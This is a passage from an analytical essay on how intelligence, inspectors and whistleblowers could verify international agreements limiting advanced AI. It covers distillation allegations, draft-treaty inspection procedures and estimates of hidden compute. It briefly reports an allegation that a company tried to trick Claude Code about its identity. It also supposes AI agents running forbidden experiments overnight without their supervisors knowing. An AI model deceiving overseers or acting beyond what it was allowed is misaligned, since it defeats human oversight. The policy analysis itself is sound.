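4. Use details in the remaining papers, such as authors' names, to find more.
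5. Combine the results and sort out which names belong to the same person or institution.
6. Have experts judge the content and quality of the research.
7. Identify the leading people and institutions.
8. Judge where the field is going.

This left 850 papers from 2018 to 2022, with more than 2,000 authors. The team concluded that China was researching general AI and that the work drew on a broad pool of talent. The research was most concentrated in Beijing, where, by the team's count, five institutions accounted for 70% of the papers. Foreign scientists contributed but didn't drive the research, and only 66 papers listed an American affiliation.

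These results are good evidence of what Chinese scientists wanted to build, but much weaker evidence of how close they were to building it. The team acknowledged that states rarely publish strategic research, so a search of journals can miss the projects that worry a rival most. They also feared that this problem could get worse if governments restrict access to their scientific papers, because rivals would probably turn to spying, which would push still more research into secrecy.

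CSET's experience also complicates the claim that the necessary agencies already exist. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues wrote that no liberal democracy had a proper system for collecting and analysing open sources on foreign science, inside or outside its intelligence services, whereas China had run one since 1958 and employed about 100,000 people on it. They proposed that the United States start with a team of about 11.

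### The September 2026 advisory

American agencies have since made much more specific claims about Chinese AI companies in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The NSA (National Security Agency) intercepts foreign communications, and CISA is the government's cybersecurity agency. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The three agencies accept that the technique is legitimate, but they object to the scale on which the Chinese companies used it and to the way they got access.

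According to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and collected billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models produce. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around regional bans, switched to another route when one stopped working, and shared subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies also say the Chinese government "likely" knew.

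Some of the allegations are detailed. The agencies accuse Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write its own software, and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

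Nobody could have learned any of this by counting Chinese chips. This information also affects how to interpret the comparison between DeepSeek and Meta in the debate over compute controls. If the NSA, CISA and FBI are right, DeepSeek needed so few chip-hours partly because its algorithms were better and partly because it had help from models that other companies had trained on far more chips.

The public has to take much of this on trust, because the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models, the rough dates and the skills that the two companies wanted to copy, but include no account records that an outsider could check. Much of the evidence may have come from the American companies' own logs, since the requests arrived on their servers. If so, the advisory is weaker evidence that the agencies can see inside a Chinese laboratory. To know which Chinese model was trained on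 the answers, however, the agencies would have needed more than the logs, such as an informant, an intercepted message or a close comparison of the models.

At least one detail in the agencies' account is inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until late September 2025. The agencies may have given the wrong end date, and this error doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is hard to know how many other errors the evidence they kept secret contains.

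The White House had already made the general accusation in April, in a memo from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The advisory added the names. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were groundless, that developers everywhere use distillation, and that China would retaliate if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, complained that the agencies had provided no evidence and repeated the ministry's claim that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

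The ministry has a point about double standards if that claim is true. But calling distillation normal is not the same as denying that the six companies used it in the way the agencies describe. The ministry's defence of the technique doesn't answer the agencies' strongest complaint, which is about disguised accounts and broken terms of use.

### Why analysts need to understand AI

An agency can collect the right facts and still not understand them. Hannas and colleagues knew about the $10.2 million grant in Wuhan but didn't see why it mattered. They also had no established guide to follow. Analysts have lists of warning signs for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, but people don't agree on what general AI is or what progress towards it would look like.

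The 2022 keyword list shows how easily good analysts can look in the wrong place. It includes "mind uploading", "brain transplant" and "prisoner's dilemma" but not "large language model", although the study discusses several such models and ChatGPT appeared only four months later. The 2023 study covered language models but didn't focus on them. The 12 institutions with the most papers in it are all universities or research institutes, so none of the six companies in the 2026 advisory is among them. Several of those companies didn't exist until 2023, so they could hardly have appeared in a count of papers up to 2022. An expert might still have warned that the most important work was moving into companies, where researchers have less reason to publish.

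CSET relied heavily on experts to sort the papers. In the first round, an expert's opinion counted twice as much as any other measure, such as citations or journal standing. The team admitted that outsiders could not reproduce these decisions. An expert with a different theory of how to build general AI might have chosen different papers and produced a different map.

Knowing Chinese is just as necessary. Many Chinese names look identical in the Roman alphabet, and some journals print only a surname and an initial. The team couldn't work out the Chinese characters for 30% of the first authors they found in English-language publications, even though one member of the team had written a book on the problem. An analyst who confuses two researchers called S. Zhu may wrongly conclude that one of them has disappeared.

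Secret material can be even harder to interpret. Suppose an agency intercepts a message in which a researcher says that a new method halved the compute needed in a small test. The method could lead to something important, or it could be one of the many ideas that fail at full scale. Only someone who has trained large models, or who works closely with people who have, is likely to know what to ask next. An agency has to compete with AI companies for such people. In the 11-person team that Hannas and colleagues proposed, half of the posts were for linguists and only one explicitly called for expertise in the subject.

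## The case for combining inspectors, intelligence and whistleblowers under an agreement

An intelligence agency that can't interpret what it has found could send an expert to look, if it had the right to enter. The company in the earlier example has no products but rents 2,000 chips. Rental bills and intercepted messages could make it look suspicious for years without showing what it uses the chips for. An inspector who understood AI could read its job logs and question its staff, and might have the answer in a week, but would never have heard of the company without the agency.

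Advocates of an international agreement want to combine auditing and espionage. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains why a treaty needs both. A state can show inspectors what a known team has been doing, but it can hardly prove that no other team exists. Arms control treaties therefore tend to start with declarations, in which each state lists its sites and activities. Inspectors check the list, and intelligence agencies look for anything missing from it. The list makes the agencies' work easier, because finding one undeclared site is enough to prove the list false. The supply of chips is also finite, so the more of them a state can account for, the smaller any hidden project must be.

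Wasil and colleagues compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another. Sometimes avoiding one method exposes a project to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to do that, and any of their engineers might reveal the project.

### From a tip to an inspection

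The most complete plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty that proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and allow clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents only at monitored sites. It would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. Someone could therefore legally run an unmonitored cluster of eight H100s but would be barred from doing much of the research possible on it.

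Article X of the draft sets out how states would find violations, starting with national intelligence. Each state would use its own satellites, intercepts and other technical means, and would promise not to interfere with other members' monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. The wording comes from a 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The draft would not require states to spy, because Scher and colleagues think fear of superintelligence gives governments enough reason to do so.

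States would pass their findings to an information division within the treaty's technical body. The division would also take reports from whistleblowers and would have to keep both confidential. A state with doubts about another could also question it directly. The state questioned would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer.

If the first state wasn't satisfied with the answer, it could request a challenge inspection. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would consider the evidence and could ask for more. If the council agreed to the inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Both the host and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors, who would report only what was relevant to the treaty.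 No state would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The weakest point is that the council must approve each inspection by consensus, which seems to let the United States or China veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would be risky, because the draft lets states answer credible evidence of a violation with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. A government with nothing to hide might therefore prefer to let the inspectors in, but one that was hiding a violation could use the veto to gain time.

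Another clause could discourage intelligence agencies from sharing what they know. It would require the technical body to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered, so that each could reach its own conclusions. Read literally, the clause would send an American tip about a secret Chinese data centre straight to China, perhaps with clues to how the Americans had found it. It also conflicts with the article's promise to protect whistleblowers' identities. The clause would need exceptions before any agency or informant could trust the body with information.

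### Why the treaty body would have no spies

Baker and colleagues would also leave espionage to states. National intelligence agencies already have the experience, and they have often reported violations to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. An international agency with its own spies would be a new danger to every member, whereas states already live with spying by other states.

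This arrangement leaves countries with weak intelligence services dependent on the strong ones. Baker and colleagues reply that a third country could trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each would do so in its own interest. That works only while the two remain rivals. If they quietly agreed to overlook each other's violations, the third country might never find out.

Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work could each, in principle, expose any kind of large violation, because so many people help build a frontier model. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to its first Gemini models, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A state that also wanted to defeat monitoring devices on its chips would need still more accomplices. But Baker and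 colleagues acknowledge that a state could limit the secret to a few people it had vetted and kept under surveillance.

Harack and colleagues are more doubtful and don't think a treaty should depend on such methods. A government can choose loyal staff, keep everyone else away from the secret and threaten the families of anyone who wavers, and it can't prove that it hasn't. They would rely mainly on hardware that records what chips do in a form nobody can later alter, and on a jointly guarded data centre where software checks the records. Intelligence agencies would help by catching false or incomplete declarations. But an agency may keep a discovery to itself because revealing it could expose the source, a problem Harack and colleagues call the "disclosure dilemma".

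The two reports disagree less than this suggests. Brundage helped write both, and Scher is one of the Oxford report's many authors. Both reports also predict that the methods that rely on people will be ready before the hardware, so a treaty signed in the next year or two would have to depend on people, however unreliable they are.

### Twenty-eight ways to check a research ban

Checking a ban on research is harder than checking a limit on chips, and Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms that might help. The paper groups them by target and ranks each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

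| Target | Number | Ranked highest | Others in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, followed by intelligence gathering on known and then unknown targets | Interviews, international search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review with the help of AI, followed by resident auditors | Monitoring software on work computers, statements signed by several employees, review of research plans |
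| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Scanning what models write for forbidden research, running only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous technology | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping such AI, and today's algorithms and data, from spreading |

Five of the 28 measures, including the whole last group, don't check anything in the usual sense. In one, world leaders publicly tell their officials that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders. Scher includes these measures because they would still give other states more confidence.

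Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence first for detecting covert projects because both are well established and seem most likely to work. Most of the other mechanisms also need a lead before they can start. A judge can't issue a warrant without some idea of where to search, and an interviewer needs to know whom to question. Lie detectors rank near the bottom. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests screen people reliably.

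Reviewing training runs could help expose secret research into algorithms. A hidden group with a better algorithm would still need a big cluster to benefit from it, and nearly all big clusters would be monitored under the treaty. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a declared training run, they would know that somebody had been doing forbidden research, even if they had no idea where. They could then alert intelligence agencies, whereas tips usually go from the agencies to the inspectors. This check fails if the group has its own large secret data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem of all.

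### What happened when inspectors had the right to ask

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member of the convention can ask the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to launch an inspection in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The draft AI treaty is much weaker on this point.

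The convention gives the host more time, however. The host can keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, while they watch the exits. It can then use managed access, the rules that let inspectors answer the agreed question while protecting unrelated secrets. The host may put away confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical tests to checking for certain listed substances, or let inspectors enter only a sample of buildings, which they choose. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. Some countries have written these rules into law, including Australia, whose act has a section on managed access (Australian Government, 1994).

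Managed access would suit a data centre fairly well. Inspectors could count the chips, follow the cables and compare the power supply with the declared work without seeing a model's weights. Access would be much harder to arrange in a research laboratory. Chemical inspectors can do their job with the computers logged off, but most of the evidence in an AI laboratory is on the computers.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, discussed requesting one after the April 2018 gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. The OPCW investigated that attack through a special fact-finding mission instead.

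States may have had little need to request such an inspection. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), finds that the OPCW has successfully handled a range of failures to carry out the convention, with responses that include informal clarification and technical help. But a state that requests an inspection also has to show some of its evidence, risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. The threat of an inspection may have deterred cheating, or cheats may have noticed that no state carries it out. Either way, Article X depends on a procedure that no state has tried.

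The IAEA came closer to a real test in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea admitted the agency's inspectors and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at once. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs then pointed to two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that probably held waste from this work. North Korea had tried to disguise both sites. The waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had made.

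In February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, which the agency can request when a state's declarations and routine inspections leave serious doubts. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. American officials showed the photographs to the IAEA's board in a closed meeting, and the board backed Blix. In March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement that obliged it to accept inspections. It suspended its withdrawal in June, but the special inspection never took place, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

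Scher and colleagues rightly cite this case, in a single sentence, as an example of intelligence helping an international agency. The samples raised the question, the satellites showed where to look, and the refusal of access made the suspicion much stronger. But Scher and colleagues leave out the refusal, which matters just as much for their treaty because the inspectors knew where to request access but had no means of compelling it.

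AI inspectors would also have less time to secure some evidence than nuclear inspectors do. Nuclear waste stays radioactive for a very long time, so the evidence survives a delay of some months, but a developer could delete the logs of a training run well within the 24 hours that Article X allows. Moving thousands of chips past officials who were searching every vehicle would be much harder.

### Inspectors who never leave

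Resident inspectors avoid some of these problems because they are already inside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, usually two at each. They watch daily operations, so the operator can't prepare for their arrival. Similarly, American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are on site.

The draft treaty would put American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies and projects that are hard to tell apart from forbidden research. This resembles the continuous presence that AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits call for, except that the auditors would work for governments, one of them foreign. The treaty would also let the United States and China track where researchers work and interview them. The researcher's own country could have an official present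 at the interview, which might prevent bullying, but few people would admit to a secret project in front of that official.

Nuclear plant inspections are an encouraging precedent for monitoring known AI companies, but a poor one for finding secret projects, because nobody can hide a working power reactor from its regulator for long and its owner needs a licence to run it. The inspectors also come from the same country as the plant, so the operator has less reason to worry that they will take its secrets abroad.

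Inspectors also couldn't examine every AI chip in detail on a regular schedule, because the world already has millions of them, Harack and colleagues point out. They propose that inspectors check a data centre thoroughly once, return to small parts of it after repairs or a challenge, and visit at random where checks have to be done on site. Cameras and sensors could fill some of the gaps. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and keeps over 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment.

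### Helping insiders to speak

A whistleblower can have the advantages of both a spy and an inspector, since she knows that the project exists and has seen what it does. Baker and colleagues list who might report each kind of violation. Researchers would know if a company had falsified a safety test, while builders, suppliers and finance staff might know about an undeclared data centre. Scher and colleagues add that people inside a forbidden project may themselves fear superintelligence and would speak up if it were safer.

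Whistleblowers first need a way to make contact. Encrypted messages and anonymous browsing don't protect someone whose employer has cameras above her desk or has tampered with her computer. Baker and colleagues suggest that each state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the other side controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. An employee could also check her employer's declarations on a supervised computer. Even if she knew of no violation, she might notice that the company had declared half as many chips as her team used.

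Harack and colleagues consider a version in which each visitor answers only yes or no, and the inspectors pool the answers before anyone sees them. This would protect the whistleblower and the state's other secrets. It wouldn't work if the government sent only loyal staff, or threatened to punish everyone if a single "yes" came back. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblowers can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with armed forces or secret government projects.

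Scher, by contrast, ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects. Both judgements could be right, because the best method may still be a poor one. The value of whistleblowers will also depend on how a project is staffed. They would be far more likely to expose a secret programme that borrowed 300 people from ordinary companies than one with 20 carefully chosen officers.

Someone who exposes a state's secret project will probably have to leave the country. Article X would oblige members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection, give them travel documents and help them travel safely. It would also void any contract that forbids them to speak, and treat retaliation as a violation of the treaty. Scher and colleagues point to older schemes for admitting people with valuable knowledge. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year,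 with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. The 1951 Refugee Convention might cover AI whistleblowers too, but states may need to amend it or add to it.

Money is another incentive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid them more than $2 billion since the scheme began in 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe the scheme's largest early success, in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the three received 20% of that, or $83 million.

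This model would suit AI companies better than governments. A regulator can fine a company and share the money with the whistleblower, but a secret state project pays no fine, so other governments would have to fund the reward. The draft treaty therefore leaves rewards out, and Scher and colleagues warn that some states would see rewards as payments to citizens for betraying their country. Rewards also tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when someone else can confirm the report.

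Existing American law only partly protects AI staff who blow the whistle. Many whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, but a company can do dangerous AI research without breaking any law. The SEC's whistleblower program covers violations of securities law, so it might help an employee whose company lied to investors about safety, but not one whose company told investors nothing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) fills some of this gap. Since January 2026 it has forbidden frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report problems internally. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical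 safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer in another role, who finds a hidden training run may have to rely on more general laws.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of serious dangers even where nobody had broken a law. It would also protect reports of security failures that might let a foreign power steal the technology. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the act.

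None of this would cover what people are asked to do under Article X. An American who told a Chinese official about a secret American military project could go to prison for espionage, and a Chinese citizen who told an American official about a secret Chinese one would risk at least as much. Members would have to change their secrecy laws before the people best placed to use the treaty's promises could rely on them.

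### Would states ever agree to this?

The obvious objection is that no great power would let a rival's officials into its laboratories, interview its scientists and offer asylum to any who talk. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors partly because it feared they would learn how Saddam Hussein's bodyguards and security services worked. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have seen many of the biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

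Supporters reply that the superpowers accepted something similar during the Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors permanently monitor certain missile factories from outside. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, but they couldn't go inside the factory. Negotiators had worked out in great detail what each side was willing to reveal, and the verification rules for a later treaty on long-range missiles ran to about 500 pages.

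Harack and colleagues think that data centres should be easier to open to inspectors than missile sites. An inspector walking through one sees the layout, machines and cables she came to check, but can't read a model's weights by looking at a chip. States could make inspection easier by keeping AI chips away from weapons and other military equipment. The draft treaty also allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. If a rival's spies have already learned what an inspector might see by accident, the state loses nothing by letting the inspector see it.

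This reply is convincing for data centres, but less so for research. An inspector can recognise something as large as a missile without learning how to build it. But an AI researcher's secret may be a few lines of code, and an inspector who understands them well enough to judge whether they break the rules could also steal the idea. In this respect AI research looks more like biotechnology, where states failed to agree on inspections. Automated code review might reduce the problem, if both sides could trust the reviewing program.

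In return for accepting monitoring, treaty members could go on buying chips and running existing AI models, while countries that stayed outside would have trouble getting chips at all. Scher and colleagues accept, however, that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. Baker and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, could change this quickly, just as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to rapid cooperation on other dangers.

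Governments would then have little time to prepare. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to Scher and Thiergart's earlier work, says that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras almost immediately with current technology. States would need longer to agree on what the inspectors could read, whom they could question and what would happen if a host kept them out.

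## The case that both methods would miss too much

Auditors, inspectors and spies can find a dangerous project only if it leaves signs, and they have to understand those signs in time to act. Sceptics expect monitors to find mostly buildings and chips, and to learn about new ideas, automated research and small hidden teams too late or not at all.

### Breakthroughs with nothing to photograph

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He criticizes MAIM, the theory that states will sabotage any rival project that gets close to superintelligence. To do that, a state has to know how close its rival is. Arnold thinks the theory relies too much on computing power, chips and data centres, which outsiders can see. Progress might equally come from a new algorithm, a new network design or a way to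 learn more from less data. None of these needs a new building, and the first evidence of one might be a graph on a researcher's screen.

Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials and many American developers in January 2025. The example is awkward because DeepSeek had hidden very little. A few weeks earlier, it had published a paper on V3, the model underneath R1, that included the number of chip-hours used in training. The officials seem to have overlooked this public information.

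Arnold also argues that a laboratory could use a breakthrough before its rivals understood what was happening. Agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once, including at least a dozen in the United States, and he thinks the Chinese ones are much harder to infiltrate. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its AI look worse than it is.

He worries about both false alarms and missed ones. In his example of a false alarm, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and sabotages it. In his example of a missed alarm, American spies overlook a powerful new design and China reaches superintelligence first. Fear of missing an alarm makes false ones more dangerous. A government that expects to lose everything by waiting may attack on thin evidence, and a rival that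 knows this may attack even sooner.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on how the state responds to it. Suppose the world has 200 large AI projects and one of them is dangerous. An agency watching for warning signs flags a dangerous project 90% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time. It will probably flag the dangerous project, along with about ten harmless ones. If the state inspects every flagged project, it wastes about ten trips, but if it sabotages them all, it makes about ten unprovoked attacks. Arnold's point about false alarms is therefore much more damaging to a system of threats than to a system of inspections, though his point about missed alarms is equally damaging to both.

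Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond to Arnold by name. (Hendrycks is also the editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published Arnold's criticism.) They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence and argue that rivals would be just as ignorant and frightened if nobody had proposed MAIM. Their proposals, such as graduated sabotage, regular talks and shared verification, are meant to make rivals less nervous. They add that if a state responds by fortifying its data centres and refusing to talk, the others at least learn something about its intentions.

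This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but it gives little reason to rely on spying. If agencies can't see well in any race, they will miss things with or without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that most laboratories now have such lax security that a capable state can get at their information. But that could change quickly if the laboratories improve their security, as many people are urging.

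They also think there would be time to react. They want states to treat fully automated AI research as a step worth deterring, and note that most projections put superintelligence months to years after that step, rather than the days to weeks one critic had suggested. Even months may leave too little time. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that companies use their best models internally for months before anyone outside hears of them. If going from fully automated research to superintelligence took six months and outsiders needed four to learn that it had begun, they would have two months left to check the report, argue about it and act.

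### When AI does the research

Spies recruit people, auditors interview people, and whistleblowers are people. All of this becomes less useful as AI systems take over the research.

Scher, writing for MIRI, estimated that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff. He guessed that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. Although keeping track of 500 people sounds manageable, Scher warned that verification would get harder once AI systems were good enough to drive research, which he assumed they weren't yet. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median estimate for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

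A smaller staff means fewer chances of a leak. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of talking in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person talks within the year is about 95% with a staff of 300 and about 18% with a staff of 20. The real difference is probably larger, because a state that needs only 20 people can choose the most loyal.

The people who remain may also know less. Some researchers already approve code they have barely read. An employee could answer an inspector honestly, and even pass a lie detector test, without knowing that the AI agents she supervises had run forbidden experiments overnight.

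*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap, but will also spread large amounts of noise and disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure, so human sources will become more important. It also warns that a counterintelligence service could use AI to predict where a foreign intelligence officer will meet a source. An agency might therefore depend more on a few people it can hardly approach.

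Supporters of monitoring can reply that AI agents that do research need chips. A state that replaces 280 of its 300 researchers with AI agents leaves spy agencies fewer people to recruit, but it needs a bigger data centre, which is easier to find. Chan and colleagues also expect AI systems to leave fuller logs than people do. Those logs would greatly help auditors inside a declared company, and perhaps an agency that had hacked into a secret one. They would not help with a sealed site that nobody had found, and the data centre argument gets weaker each time someone works out how to run the same model on fewer chips.

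### How much a small hidden project could do

Some supporters concede that monitors will miss something but argue that what they miss will be too small to matter. The most detailed version is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026. Thomas Larson led the work. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, make their AI research public and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

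In one branch of the scenario, China hides a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the hidden project has 0.25% of the total. About half the world's chips are doing AI research, so even if the project used all its chips for research, it would have only about 0.5% of the chips used for that purpose. The project is expected to fall steadily further behind. By the time it built a dangerous model, the lawful projects would have had better ones for years and could help defend against it.

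The 500,000 is an assumption. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is between 200,000 and 2.8 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. The median was 1.5 million, or 0.75%, before accounting for the chance that someone would find the project later. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's view as being that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. The remaining 1% would be 2 million H100-equivalents, though most would presumably belong to people with nothing to hide.

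Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed treaty. He expects the number to fall as chips wear out, but he knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

Smuggling offers some evidence of how many chips can get past the authorities. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the cases in indictments and news reports and found nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Allowing for false allegations and undetected cases, it put the total smuggled into China at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, about as much computing power as the American company xAI had.

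| Hidden or smuggled chips | H100-equivalents | Share of about 20 million (world, end of 2025) | Share of about 200 million (scenario, start of 2029) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher's low guess | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Scher's high guess, and the hidden project in the scenario | 500,000 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Epoch AI's median for smuggling | 660,000 | 3.3% | 0.33% |

Epoch AI's median partly assumes that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the diverted chips. Nobody has measured this share. Epoch AI allowed for a range of 10% to 80%, guided partly by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Evidence sometimes turns up late. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The smugglers also had an easier task than a treaty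 violator would, because selling these chips is legal inside China and dealers could advertise.

The shares in the last column of the table are tiny mainly because the scenario's lawful stock is ten times larger. A small share matters in a race, where the hidden project has to keep up with everyone else, but it matters much less under MIRI's treaty, which would stop the race. If the lawful projects stand still, even a very slow hidden project will eventually pass them.

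Half a million chips is a little under a fifth of China's total computing power, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. In principle, 500,000 H100s could do that much work in less than six hours, and even the 10,000 in Scher's low guess could do it in 12 days. V3 is nowhere near superintelligence, but training it took roughly three times as many operations as MIRI's treaty would allow. A hidden project could therefore break the treaty's limit repeatedly with only 10,000 chips.

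One of the scenario's authors accepted part of this point in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. The author was replying to a proposal that states dismantle the factories that make advanced chips and pause AI for much longer. The reply said that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a lot in a long pause. By 2040 the project could have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and be a few years away from automating AI research. Its 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1 million to 10 million chips running the old algorithms.

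The hidden project might not have to invent those algorithms itself. *Lock Down the Labs*, an older essay from Situational Awareness, predicted that algorithmic secrets would soon matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger, and said a spy could pick them up at San Francisco parties. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China has growing motives to steal AI technology, including algorithms and practical know-how, because the best models now give their owners an advantage in cyberattack and defence. A leak wouldn't change the 0.25%, since the lawful projects would have the same algorithms. But the hidden project would then lag only in chips, and would reach any fixed level of danger sooner.

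Automated research would help in a similar way if each AI researcher needed few chips. Suppose each needs ten, and the project uses half of its 500,000 chips to run AI researchers and the other half for their experiments. It would have 25,000 AI researchers, five times the human technical staff that Scher counts at the top companies. The lawful projects could still run far more, so the project wouldn't win a race against them, but having very few human employees might no longer make it slow.

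If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the importance of scale, a hidden project with 10,000 chips might steal a brilliant idea and gain little from it. A project with 500,000 chips could gain more. The argument that small scale limits hidden projects is therefore fairly strong when lawful AI keeps advancing and the hidden project is near the bottom of these estimates, but weak during a long pause with half a million chips missing.

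### The danger of watching researchers too closely

If monitors can't rely on compute controls, they will want to watch people. Critics fear that governments would use this surveillance against dissidents, or scare scientists away from lawful work.

MIRI's treaty would forbid research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, or that undermines verification. Scher admits that MIRI doesn't yet have a good, precise definition of such research. A vague ban would let officials decide whose work was suspicious. An authoritarian government could open a treaty investigation into a computer scientist because she had criticised the ruling party, and foreign inspectors might have no way to tell it from a legitimate one.

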